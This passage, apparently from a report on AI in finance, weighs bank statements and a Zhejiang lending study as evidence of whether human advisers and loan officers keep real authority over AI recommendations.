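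Most public evidence from banks consists of their own statements. Morgan Stanley says its AI tools support advisers and preserve their relationships with clients, and JPMorgan Chase reported 200,000 users of its internal AI system within eight months of its release. Sisodia, who collected these accounts, treats them as evidence of what the banks deployed, not as independent proof of the effects. The accounts don't show whether an adviser's decision stands when it conflicts with the AI's, or how disagreeing affects the adviser's bonus. The Canadian institutions that met at Mila regarded human judgement as the final authority on high-stakes decisions, but the effectiveness of human oversight "remains questionable", according to the same discussion.

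Chen and colleagues' study of the small-business lender in Zhejiang offers much better evidence of real authority, because the lender's records show that officers' overrides took effect.
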